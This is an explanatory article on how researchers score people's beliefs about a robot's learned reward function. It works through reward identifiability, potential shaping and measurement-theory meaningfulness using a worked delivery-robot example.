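# What counts as a correct belief about a robot's learned reward

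## What does it mean to score a person's belief about a robot's reward?

A reward function assigns a number to each thing a robot does. A robot that plans with one looks for the behaviour with the highest total, so anyone who knows the function has a good idea of what the robot will do. Many robots now learn their reward function from people, because it is hard to write an equation for what someone means by safe driving or a well-laid table. The person teaching the robot cannot directly see what it has learned, so researchers in human-robot interaction test people's understanding by asking questions about the robot's reward and marking the answers. To do this, they need a correct answer to compare each response with. There are several possible choices for the correct answer, and the same person can get quite different marks depending on which one the researchers use.

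### Rewards and how robots learn them

A state describes the robot and its surroundings at one moment, for example the robot's position and battery charge. An action is something the robot can do in a state, such as driving one metre north. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, and a policy is a rule that determines what the robot does in each state. The reward function assigns a number to each step of a trajectory, and the return is the sum of those numbers. In many problems, a discount factor makes later rewards count for less.

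Much of the research on teaching robots uses a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of features. A feature is a measurable property of behaviour. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, work with a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered table, and their four features are the distance to a laptop, the distance to a person, the height above the table and how upright the cup is. If f(τ) lists the feature totals of a trajectory τ, and w lists one weight per feature, the return is

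R(τ) = w · f(τ) = w₁f₁(τ) + w₂f₂(τ) + …

A negative weight marks something the robot avoids, and the ratios between weights determine its trade-offs. A robot with weights of −1 per metre travelled and −3 per metre of mud will lengthen its route by up to three metres to avoid one metre of mud.

Two common sources of evidence about the weights are demonstrations and comparisons. Learning a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. It assumes that people are more likely to demonstrate trajectories that score higher under their own reward. In the standard version that Merker and colleagues build on, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(β × return), where β represents how reliably the person picks good trajectories. The algorithm searches for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable.

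*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) uses comparisons instead. When the teacher marks trajectory A as better than trajectory B, the robot infers that w · (f(A) − f(B)) ≥ 0 and discounts every set of weights that breaks this condition. Suppose the teacher prefers a dry ten-metre route to a six-metre route with two metres of mud. Two metres of mud must then be at least as bad as four metres of extra travel, so mud must weigh at least twice as heavily as distance. Each further comparison narrows the range of possible weights. Some range usually remains, but the basic case is easier to follow if the robot has settled on a single set of weights.

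### The intended reward, the learned reward and the belief

The intended reward is the reward function the teacher wants the robot to have. The learned reward is the one the robot currently has. The teacher, or anyone else watching the robot, has a belief about the learned reward, and that belief may match neither reward.

The coffee cup example shows how the learned reward can differ from the intended one. A demonstrator who cares about the laptop may be so busy keeping the cup upright that the arm passes the laptop at widely varying distances. As Merker and colleagues point out, the demonstrations then look the same as those of someone who does not care about the laptop, and the robot may give it little weight. If the demonstrator assumes that the robot will keep clear of the laptop, they are wrong about the learned reward even though they know the intended one.

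A score of a person's belief compares the belief with the reward the robot learned, so a person can be right even when the robot has learned the wrong reward. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) reports an example. Ten people taught a robot arm to sort cups onto shelves by answering twelve questions. For each question, the arm showed two motions and the person picked the better one. The researchers set up the arm so that it never learned which cup to pick up. Afterwards, the participants rated how well it had learned each preference. When the robot chose its questions partly to show what it had learned, people correctly judged that it had learned the shelf and the position on the shelf but not the cup. When it chose questions only to gain information, their ratings were near the middle of the scale for every preference, including those it had learned. If the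 researchers had scored beliefs against the intended reward, the correct judgement about the cup would have counted as an error.

The same experiment also produced the opposite case. In a dish-stacking task, the robot could usually do what the person wanted after two to four questions. People working with the purely information-seeking robot never judged it ready, so they answered all twelve questions. They stopped after about six with the other robot.

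Ten people is a small sample, but Habibian and colleagues found the same separation with 100 simulated users. They measured "robot regret", the reward lost, judged by the person's true preferences, when the robot acts on what it has learned, and "human error", the gap between what the robot has learned and what the person thinks it has learned. Information-seeking questions reduced regret quickly but left human error no lower than random questions did. The human error result is partly due to the simulation's design, because the simulated users interpreted questions with the same model that the revealing robot used to choose them, so the study with real people is better evidence about human error.

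### Why a teacher needs an accurate belief

Teachers correct what they think the robot has wrong. If they are mistaken about what it has learned, they spend effort on things it already knows and miss what it still needs to learn. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) notes that a good teacher would choose the action that teaches the robot most, which requires tracking the robot's current estimate of the reward, something a person may not be able to do unaided.

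Mirenzi and Admoni describe a household robot that several family members teach to lay the table. One teaches where the cutlery goes on Monday, another corrects the position of the mug on Thursday, and then the first teaches the mug's position again. They use the term "teacher-model drift" for the gap between the robot's actual state and the teacher's picture of it. In their simulations, a teacher who knew both the target and the learner's exact state needed about half as many rounds as a learner that chose its own questions. When four teachers took turns without seeing each other's lessons, they lost part of that advantage.

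Next, 101 people shared the teaching with a simulated co-teacher. When the learner made statements chosen to correct the teacher's outdated picture of it, it finished closer to the true reward than when it made no statements or gave plain summaries of its average belief. However, the participants' own lessons improved the learner more with corrective statements than with no statements, but not more than with plain summaries. The overall advantage over plain summaries may come partly from the co-teacher, a program that took every statement into account perfectly.

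Watching the robot is not always enough to correct a teacher. Merker and colleagues asked 12 people to give a real arm further demonstrations in one of three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the arm carry out what it had learned, or after the robot named the feature it was uncertain about. On average, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale when the robot named the feature, but worsened by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after watching. The gain is small and depends partly on the algorithm, which gave extra weight to demonstrations of the named feature. The researchers did not ask participants what they believed the robot had learned, so the experiment shows the value of the information but does not measure belief.

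Asking people how well they understand a robot is simpler than scoring their beliefs, but it measures their confidence, and a confident person can be mistaken. Researchers often ask such questions. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) cites questionnaire items such as "I could tell what the robot had learned". Confidence and accuracy can also change separately. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026), people taught a virtual agent a rule for sorting cards. When the agent detected and addressed their mistaken ideas about its knowledge, the 30 people in the analysis gave more informative lessons but reported no significantly greater confidence in what it understood.

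### The three choices in a score

To find out whether a belief is accurate, a researcher has to choose a reference, the kind of answer to ask the person for, and a rule for comparing that answer with the reference.

The reference is the answer that counts as correct. When people describe a reward by its features, Sanneman and Shah use the robot's own features and weights as the ground truth. A researcher could instead use the robot's ranking of a set of trajectories, or the route it would take.

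A person's belief can be scored from almost any answer that depends on it. Sanneman and Shah propose four kinds, from a free description to a demonstration, and Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey used a rating for each preference. Callaghan and colleagues took one answer from the teaching itself. Their participants ended a session when they thought the agent knew the rule, so each card placed after the agent had learned it suggested that the teacher underrated the agent. The agents did not differ significantly in the number of these extra cards but did differ in how informative the lessons were, so the choice of measure can determine whether a study finds a difference.

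The comparison rule turns the reference and the answer into a number, and small changes to the rule can change that number. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025) describes a study in which 150 people taught a virtual robot a puzzle with coloured tokens. Teachers wrote down what each lesson should convey, a language model turned the sentence into a list of concepts, and the researchers scored that list against what the robot learned in that round. In one worked example, the teacher wants to convey different shapes and different colours, but the chosen tokens have three colours and only two shapes, so the robot learns only the colours. The paper gives this a mismatch of 0.5, which matches dividing the one match by the two concepts intended. Its printed formula divides by the number of concepts learned, which is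 one, and so gives a mismatch of zero.

Their score compares what the teacher intended to teach with what the robot learned, so a teacher who can see that the robot missed the shapes may still score poorly. This comparison is useful for improving lessons, but it does not test what the teacher believes the robot has learned.

### The delivery example

In an invented example, a robot delivers parcels and can take one of three routes. Its learned reward has three features: metres travelled (weight −1), metres of mud (−3) and recharge stops (+2). There is no discount.

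| Route | Metres travelled | Metres of mud | Recharge stops | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 0 | −12 |
| C | 11 | 0 | 1 | −9 |

The robot takes route C, which is one metre longer than route A but includes a recharge stop. The extra metre lowers the reward by 1, and the stop adds 2. People reason about robots in these terms. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), participants predicted a robot's actions, and one learner in a taxi task judged that a detour to the recharge station was not worth the extra distance.

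Suppose the teacher never meant recharging to earn anything and intended the weights to be (−1, −3, 0). Under those weights, route A is best at −10 and route C scores −11. The robot has then learned the wrong reward, but an observer who expects it to take route C is still right.

Three observers, Ana, Ben and Cara, have watched the robot work, and each states the weights they think it has learned. The reference is the robot's list of learned weights, and the elicited answer is the observer's list. The simplest comparison rule is the Euclidean distance between the two lists, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. For Ben the differences are 0, 1.4 and 0.8, so the distance is √(0 + 1.96 + 0.64) = 1.61.

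| | Metres travelled | Metres of mud | Recharge stops | Distance from the learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | −1 | −3 | +2 | 0 |
| Ana | −2 | −6 | +4 | 3.74 |
| Ben | −1 | −1.6 | +1.2 | 1.61 |
| Cara | −1 | −2.5 | +6 | 4.03 |

This rule ranks Ben as the most accurate by a wide margin, even though his weight for mud is only about half the robot's. Ana doubled every weight, which kept all of the robot's ratios. Cara has the weight for distance exactly right and the one for mud nearly right, but she comes last because of a single weight. Different reward functions can produce the same behaviour, so two lists of weights can differ and still imply the same behaviour from the robot. Whether Ben understands this robot best depends on which of these differences should count as mistakes.

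## Which rewards lead to the same behaviour?

Ana doubled every weight on the robot's list. With her weights, route A has a return of −20, route B −24 and route C −18. Each return is twice the robot's own, so route C still has the highest. This holds for any robot and any set of routes, because multiplying a reward function by a positive constant multiplies every return by that constant and keeps their order the same. This change is called positive scaling. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to counting money in cents instead of dollars.

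Other changes to the reward don't change a robot's behaviour but are harder to spot. Some add a heavily weighted feature, and some even reverse the sign of a weight.

### Potential shaping

A potential is a function Φ that assigns a number to each state. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from state s to state s', where γ is the discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999 and proved that it preserves the optimal policies, whatever the environment's dynamics (the probability that each action in a state leads to each next state).

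The proof rests on a cancellation. Take a trajectory through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. Discounting multiplies the term added at step t by γᵗ, so the total added to the return is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign (a telescoping sum). If the trajectory goes on forever and γ is below 1, the last term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), shrinks to zero. If the trajectory stops at a terminal state, that term is zero because the definition of shaping requires a potential of zero there. Either way, the return changes by −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every trajectory from that starting point. The robot cannot choose where it starts, so shaping does not change its choices. This also holds when outcomes are random, because the terms cancel on every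 trajectory and therefore on average.

Suppose the delivery robot's goal is 6 metres from the depot, and someone adds a bonus of 5 for every metre the robot moves closer to the goal and deducts 5 for every metre it moves away. Without discounting, this is potential shaping with Φ(s) equal to −5 times the distance to the goal. Route B runs straight to the goal and earns 6 × 5 = 30. If route A begins with two metres in the wrong direction, it loses 10 and then earns 40 over the remaining eight metres, for a total of 30. Route C also starts at the depot and ends at the goal, so it earns 30 too.

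| Route | Return without the bonus | Return with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | 20 |
| B | −12 | 18 |
| C | −9 | 21 |

The robot still takes route C, but its largest weight is now +5 for progress. Someone reading the list of weights could easily conclude that progress matters most to this robot.

The bonus is harmless only if it has this form. Without the deduction, the robot could back up a metre and drive forward again, lose 2 for the distance, gain 5 from the bonus, and repeat this forever. The bonus must also account for discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9 per metre, a flat 5 per metre adds 23.4 to route B but only 13.6 to route A, so the muddy route B scores higher than the dry route A. The correct shaping term gives 7.5 for the first metre of route B and adds exactly 30 to every route.

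Whether two rewards lead to the same behaviour also depends on how an episode can end. If the robot could give up and stay at the depot, its return would be 0, which is higher than the return of any of the three routes under the original reward. The progress bonus adds nothing for staying, so it would make the robot deliver instead of giving up. Proper shaping would set the potential of this ending to zero and add 30 to the return for giving up too.

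Adding the same constant to the reward at every step is a special case of shaping when tasks never end, because a potential of k in every state adds (γ − 1)k to each step. If trajectories stop at different times, adding a constant can change which one the robot chooses. For example, subtracting 1 from the reward of every metre gives routes A and C −20 each and route B −18, so the robot would take route B through the mud.

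### Changes that chance or the environment hides

Some rewards depend on the state in which a step ends, which the robot may not fully control. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines S'-redistribution, or redistribution over successor states. This changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their probability-weighted average the same.

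Suppose one metre of route A is a ramp on which the robot slips with probability 0.2. Its learned reward for that metre is −1 whether it slips or not. A second reward function gives +1 when it keeps its grip and −9 when it slips. The average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1, the same as the learned reward. A robot that maximises its expected return makes the same plans with either function, even though only the second penalises slipping.

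Redistribution needs a reward that depends on the next state, as Skalse and colleagues point out. Feature-based rewards often depend only on the current state and the action, which leaves nothing to redistribute.

Two rewards also lead to the same behaviour if they differ only on transitions the robot can never make. A transition is a step from one state to another by a particular action. It is impossible if its probability in the environment is zero, and unreachable if no possible trajectory from a starting state includes it. For example, a penalty of 1,000 for falling into a canal does not affect the trips of a robot in a town without canals. The learned reward may still contain the penalty, but watching the robot in that town cannot show whether it does.

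### What an observer can work out

Skalse and colleagues put these changes into one framework. They treat a policy, a ranking or a set of human answers as an object computed from a reward function. Reward functions that produce the same object belong to the same class, and they call this division into classes the object's invariance partition. Someone who sees only the object can narrow the reward down only to one class, even with unlimited data.

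In a simple version of the delivery example, the returns of the three routes determine their ranking, and the ranking determines the best route. Ignoring ties, there are six possible rankings but only three possible best routes, so each best-route class combines two ranking classes. The best route does not determine the ranking, because if C is best, A could still rank above or below B. In general, one object determines another only if each class of the second is made up of one or more whole classes of the first.

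The same rule determines whether a learned reward is good enough for a purpose. If a robot learns a reward from comparisons and someone wants the best policy, the remaining uncertainty is harmless as long as all rewards that would produce the same comparisons have the same optimal policies.

The table lists what Skalse and colleagues proved about five kinds of evidence. They assume a finite number of states and actions, a discount factor below 1, fixed dynamics, unlimited data and people whose behaviour matches the model exactly. The last assumption rarely holds, so the table shows the most that anyone could learn from each kind of evidence.

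| Evidence | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| The set of all optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and changes to unreachable transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories | The same changes, positive scaling, and in some environments more |
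| Preferences over lotteries | The same changes and positive scaling, but nothing more |

A Boltzmann-rational policy takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × advantage), where the advantage is the action's expected return minus that of the best action, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. If the choice of route is a single decision and β is 1, the robot would choose route C about 71% of the time with its own weights and 88% of the time with Ana's doubled weights. The scale of the reward can therefore be inferred from how often the robot makes mistakes, which would be impossible if it always acted optimally.

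This works only if the observer knows β, because doubling β has the same effect as doubling the reward. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) therefore fix the scale by convention in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They study a closely related model of noisy choice and show that the logarithm of the choice probabilities is one of the rewards that explain the choices. For the delivery robot, this reward is −0.35 for route C, −1.35 for A and −3.35 for B, which are the original returns plus 8.65. It predicts every choice but has no terms for metres, mud or recharging.

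Researchers pick out a single reward from the class by adding a normalisation, such as setting the reward for one reference action in each state to zero. If route A is the reference, route C has a reward of 1 and route B has a reward of −2.

Noisy comparisons also contain information about the size of the gap between two trajectories' returns. In the usual model, the probability that a person prefers one trajectory to the other depends on that gap. With β equal to 1, people would prefer route C to route A about 73% of the time, and the logarithm of 0.73/0.27 recovers the gap of 1. A person who never makes mistakes prefers C every time, whether the gap is 1 or 100, so noiseless answers are less informative than noisy ones. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each comparison many times, so a study with a few dozen answers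 per person could not rely on it.

Comparisons can also reveal changes to the reward that don't affect the policy. If a person compared a trip that included a slip on the ramp with an otherwise identical trip without one, their answer would distinguish the two ramp rewards. Comparing trips from different depots would reveal the progress bonus, because it adds 30 to a trip that starts 6 metres from the goal and 50 to one that starts 10 metres away. This is why the table requires equal potentials at all starting states. If people can also compare fragments of trajectories, including a single step against no step, their noisy answers determine the reward of every possible transition.

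Noiseless comparisons give only an order, which is not always enough for planning. If a fourth road turns out like route C half the time and like route B the other half, its expected return is −10.5, so the robot prefers route A, at −10. If A's return were −11 instead, the order of the three original routes would still be C, A, B, but the robot would prefer the fourth road to A.

How much an order reveals about the reward depends on the environment. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples with trajectory fragments, two small rewards in a row equal one larger reward, and this tie fixes the ratio between the small and larger rewards. In another, only one transition has a non-zero reward, and the order fits any positive value for it. For complete trajectories, Skalse and colleagues identify some changes to the reward that the order cannot reveal, but they don't determine the full set.

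Preferences between gambles, or lotteries, recover the missing distances between returns. Someone who shares the robot's reward is indifferent between route A for certain and a gamble that gives C with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, since both are worth −10. A's return is therefore two-thirds of the way from B's to C's. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such preferences determine the returns up to a positive multiple and an added constant. Skalse and colleagues show that the multiple corresponds to positive scaling of the reward and the constant to shaping with equal potentials at the starting states.

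Some robot-learning papers now describe their results in these terms. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated robots from comparisons. It treats the learned reward as a proxy in the same class as the true reward, and does not say that it recovers the true reward itself.

### Ranking every policy or sharing the best one

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determined which rewards rank all policies in the same order, a question the 2023 paper had left open. For fixed dynamics and a fixed discount factor, two rewards do so exactly when potential shaping, positive scaling and redistribution can turn one into the other. Policies may choose at random, so the two rewards must also rank gambles alike, which is a stricter condition than ranking three routes alike. A measure of distance between rewards would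 naturally assign zero to pairs that rank all policies alike, and the STARC distances, which Skalse and Abate also discuss, assign zero to all those pairs and no others.

Many more rewards share only their optimal policies. To construct one, choose any new value ψ(s) for each state. Then set the rewards so that

expected value of [R(s, a, s') + γψ(s')] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that were optimal before and strict inequality for all the others. The optimal actions stay optimal, and every other action falls short by whatever amount one likes.

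Shaping and redistribution leave every action's advantage unchanged, and scaling multiplies all advantages by the same number. Therefore, if two rewards rank all policies the same way, each mistake is equally bad relative to the others under both rewards. If the rewards share only their optimal policies, the same actions are mistakes under both, but how bad those mistakes are may differ completely.

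In the delivery example, the robot's weights give route A a return 1 lower than route C's, and route B a return 3 lower. With Ana's weights the shortfalls are 2 and 6, in the same proportion. If the robot's weight for mud changes from −3 to −1.75, route B's return becomes −9.5, which is only 0.5 below route C's and higher than route A's. Route C is still best, so nobody who watches the robot choose among the three routes would notice the change. If the charging station closed and route C became unavailable, a robot with the original weights would take route A, which is dry, and one with the altered weights would take route B, through the mud.

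Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of disagreement is possible in every environment except those with a single state and two actions, where knowing the better action determines the entire order.

### The same rewards in a different environment

Changing the probabilities, like closing a route, can separate rewards that looked the same. Suppose the robot gets new tyres and no longer slips on the ramp. With the reward of −1 for either outcome, route A still has a return of −10 and the robot takes route C. With the redistributed reward, the ramp now always gives a reward of +1, so route A's return rises to −8 and the robot switches to A.

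Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger version. For any reward function and any two sets of dynamics, we can find a second reward function that is equivalent to the first by redistribution under the old dynamics but has whatever expected rewards we want under the new dynamics, wherever the two sets differ. For each action, the second function has to satisfy two linear equations, one that preserves the expected reward under the old dynamics and one that sets it to the desired value under the new dynamics. These equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

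The change in dynamics can be small. If the probability of a slip falls from 0.2 to 0.1, rewards of 201 for a good grip and −809 for a slip still average −1 under the old conditions, but they average 100 under the new ones. The rewards have to be more extreme as the change gets smaller, and a learning algorithm that favours small or simple rewards might never learn them, but the theorem shows that the data alone cannot rule them out. The theorem requires rewards that depend on the next state, so it does not apply to a robot whose reward does not depend on outcomes.

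Potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any dynamics, but it can alter them if the discount factor changes, as the flat progress bonus showed. Skalse and Abate prove that if a kind of behaviour is the same with or without shaping, a reward learned from it may have the wrong optimal policies under any other discount factor. The only exceptions are environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

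### Linear rewards and behavioural equivalence classes

For a linear reward, these classes have a simple geometry. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use a definition that they credit to Brown and Niekum (2019). The behavioural equivalence class of a policy π is the set of all weights w for which

w · (μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

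for every state s and every alternative action b. Here μ(s, a) is the list of expected discounted feature totals if the robot takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. Each inequality requires the policy's own action to be at least as good as one alternative.

Each inequality defines a half-space of weights, bounded by a plane through the origin. The class is the intersection of these half-spaces. It is a cone, so it contains every positive multiple of each of its members. It also contains the list of all zeros, because every behaviour is optimal when all the weights are zero.

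The delivery robot's choice of route C gives two inequalities. C must be at least as good as A, so w₁ + w₃ ≥ 0, and at least as good as B, so 5w₁ − 2w₂ + w₃ ≥ 0. The learned weights (−1, −3, +2) satisfy both, with left-hand sides of 1 and 3. If someone also reports that the robot ranks A above B, this adds 4w₁ − 2w₂ ≥ 0 and narrows the cone of compatible weights.

Larian and colleagues prove that complete sets of comparisons generally leave a smaller class of possible rewards than complete sets of demonstrations, because demonstrations do not rank the inferior trajectories against each other. With only five pieces of feedback in one small gridworld (a simulated map of square cells), they found that demonstrations left the smaller class, because each demonstration implies many inequalities while a comparison supplies one.

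Even the full ranking of these routes does not determine the weights. Adding (1, 2, −1) to the weights raises the return of every route by 10, so the ranking stays the same.

| Weights for metres, mud and recharge stops | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −3, +2) | −10 | −12 | −9 |
| (0, −1, +1) | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| (+1, +1, 0) | 10 | 8 | 11 |

A robot with the weights in the last row is rewarded for distance and for mud but not for recharging. It still takes route C and ranks the routes in the same order, with the same gaps between their returns. An observer could never tell the three rows apart from choices among these routes, however noisy or numerous the choices were. This equivalence is potential shaping in another form. Skalse and colleagues prove, in their discounted setting, that if two rewards' returns differ by the same constant on every possible trajectory from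 the starting states, the rewards differ only by shaping and by changes to unreachable transitions.

Larian and colleagues use such directions to prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment may not identify the weights. Suppose a direction in the space of weights is perpendicular to every difference between the feature totals of trajectories that the environment allows. Moving the weights along that direction then changes no comparison in that environment. In a second environment, where some difference is not perpendicular to the direction, a large enough move along it reverses a comparison.

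The direction (1, 2, −1) is perpendicular to every difference between routes A, B and C. Suppose the robot now works on another street, where it can choose between dry roads of 5 and 8 metres. It takes the short road with the learned weights and the long one with the weights (+1, +1, 0). Seeing it take the short road once therefore rules out the last row of the table, which no amount of evidence from the old routes could do. This doesn't rule out the middle row, because a robot with a weight of 0 for distance is indifferent between the two roads and might take the short one.

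Larian and colleagues tested whether extra environments help, using 50 simulated gridworlds that shared one reward but had different layouts, with 10 kept for testing. Their program first chose environments that supplied different inequalities, then chose feedback within them. With demonstrations, it used about four environments on average, and the rewards it learned caused no loss in the test environments. With the same budget, randomly drawn feedback used about five environments and gave clearly worse rewards. The variety of the environments apparently mattered more than their number, though the simulated teacher knew the true reward and never made an error.

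Amin and Singh had studied the same effect with an experimenter who can redesign the environment. Each state has its own reward, and an agent that always behaves optimally moves through a maze. If it takes the shortest path to a square x from everywhere, x may be the only rewarding square, or another square y may have a smaller reward. A maze with different walls can show that y has value. A further maze shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which limits the ratio between the two rewards. The rewards consistent with each maze form a polytope, a region with flat sides, and each new maze can narrow the set of rewards consistent with all of them.

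With complete control over the dynamics, the experimenter can approximate all the rewards with few experiments. The first experiments have the agent choose between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. Later experiments offer it a choice between staying in some state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent. For d states and an error of at most ε, the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), because each one tests many states at once. Amin and Singh consider this much control unrealistic. But when they simulated mazes of 100 squares with rewards between 0 and 10, the best method that used a single maze had an average worst-case error of more than 5.

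Some ambiguity remains even after every possible experiment. Amin and Singh consider rewards that depend on one state at a time. They prove that two such reward functions produce the same optimal policies in all environments with the same states exactly when they differ only by positive scaling and an added constant. Other kinds of shaping are excluded because a shaping term normally depends on two states. Ana's doubled weights are a positive scaling, so no experiment of this kind could count against them.

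## What makes a belief about a reward correct?

Ana believes that a metre of mud lowers the robot's reward by 6, but under the robot's stored weight it lowers the reward by 3. Whether she is wrong depends on what a belief about a reward has to match.

On the literal view, the belief must match what the robot stores. On the invariance view, a statement can be right or wrong only if its truth value is the same for every reward in the equivalence class. Differences within the class are only notational, so they should not affect anyone's score. On the purpose view, no single class suits every test, because someone predicting the robot's next trip can ignore differences that matter to someone teaching it.

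### Matching the stored numbers

The stored weights exist, researchers can read them, and every question about them has an answer, which makes the literal view attractive. But how a robot stores its reward depends partly on choices that have nothing to do with its task. Suppose a second delivery robot has the same reward written in units half the size, so that its weights are (−2, −6, +4). The two robots always make the same trips. The three observers keep their beliefs, and a researcher measures how far each belief is from each robot's stored weights.

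| | Distance from (−1, −3, +2) | Distance from (−2, −6, +4) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3.74 | 0 |
| Ben | 1.61 | 5.31 |
| Cara | 4.03 | 4.15 |

Ben drops from first place to last between the columns, although the observers' beliefs and the robots' behaviour stay the same. A defender of the literal view can consistently reply that the scores should differ because the robots store different numbers, but the scores then partly measure whether people guessed a unit that nobody told them.

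### Statements that survive a change of scale

Psychologists faced this problem long before roboticists did. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether it is possible to measure human sensation, and after seven years of debate its members still disagreed. Stevens (1946) responded in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in the changes they permit to the values. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, records only order, so it permits any change that keeps the order. An interval scale, such as temperature in Fahrenheit or centigrade, permits multiplying every value by a positive constant and adding another constant. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero and permits only multiplication by a positive constant.

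Suppes and Zinnes (1963) turned this into a test in *Basic Measurement Theory*. A numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permissible change of scale. In their example, the maximum temperature is 100 °F one day and 110 °F the next. "Today was 1.10 times as hot as yesterday" fails the test because the ratio is 1.10 in Fahrenheit but 1.15 in centigrade, where the maxima are 37.8 and 43.3. Statements about ratios of differences pass. If the maxima on three days are 60, 79 and 99 °F, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and centigrade.

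A meaningful statement can be false. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* quotes the measurement theorist Roberts, who gives the example of claiming to weigh twice as much as an elephant, which is false in both pounds and kilograms. In another passage, in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, Roberts traces the definition of meaningfulness to Suppes and Zinnes and says the idea was already implicit in Stevens's permissible changes.

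If the permissible changes are positive scaling and shaping, the robot's returns behave like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where ratios are meaningful only between differences. Route A's return is 1.11 times route C's under the learned weights but 0.95 times in the version with the progress bonus, so that ratio isn't meaningful. The gap between A and B is twice the gap between C and A in both versions and under Ana's weights.

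### What someone can get right or wrong about the delivery robot

The table shows how rewriting the learned reward affects the truth of five statements. The last column describes a change in how the programmer counts the features.

| Statement | Doubling the weights | Shaping | Counting dry and muddy metres separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mud costs 3" | Changes | Can change | Changes |
| "Mud costs three times as much as a metre" | Stays | Can change | Changes |
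| "It will drive up to three extra metres to avoid one metre of mud" | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| "It prefers A to B" | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| "It is rewarded for progress" | Stays | Can change | Stays |

"Mud costs 3" has the same fault as "Ada is three taller than Boris", an example from Mayo-Wilson's *Measured Inference* that is nonsense until someone adds inches or feet. Adding "in the robot's stored units" to "Mud costs 3" would make it true, but an observer who has only watched the robot can't know those units. Dzhafarov, in *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, and Dimensional Analysis*, argues that any unambiguous statement that fails the test can be repaired by spelling out the constants that depend on the choice of measurement. The researcher can therefore use the test to find what a statement leaves out. Here the missing constant is the cost of a metre,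 and adding it gives the second statement in the table.

That statement stays true when the reward is doubled, but shaping can make it false. Suppose the potential rises by 3 for every metre the robot drives into the muddy stretch and drops back to zero when it leaves. Shaping then cancels the penalty for mud while the robot is in it and subtracts 6 when the robot leaves. Route B still has a return of −12, but no metre of mud carries three times the penalty of a dry metre.

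The ratio also depends on how the programmer defines the features. The original list counts a muddy metre twice, once as distance and once as mud. If the programmer counts dry and muddy metres separately, their weights become −1 and −4, and a recharge stop stays at +2. Every route still has the same return, so the reward function is the same, but the ratio is now four. An observer who answers "four times" may understand the robot perfectly but count metres differently from the researcher. The third statement avoids this problem because it describes a trade-off between complete trips.

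The statement "It is rewarded for progress" is false of the robot's learned weights. Adding the shaping bonus of 5 per metre makes the statement true without changing any of the robot's trips. If the bonus did not also deduct for metres lost, it would not be shaping, and the statement would describe a real difference in behaviour. Anyone who asks participants whether the statement is true has to define progress before marking the answers.

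### Which class to use

The invariance view is indefinite until someone chooses a class of rewards. One option is the class of all rewards that fit what people have seen the robot do. The robot's choices among routes A, B and C also fit the weights (0, −1, +1), under which it would drive any distance to avoid mud. If the class includes that reward, the statement about three extra metres is neither right nor wrong. But the learned weights determine what the robot would do on a new street, and an observer who says "three metres" is right about that, even if they guessed.

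Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of unidentifiability. In representational unidentifiability, two reward functions express the same incentives in different ways, as Ana's doubled weights do. In experimental unidentifiability, two rewards express different incentives, but the environments so far have not revealed the difference. Amin and Singh consider the representational kind superficial, and count an algorithm as successful if it finds any member of the class of equivalent rewards, "not the literal R". When we score people, a difference in representation is not an error, while a difference that the evidence could not reveal is an error the observer could not have avoided.

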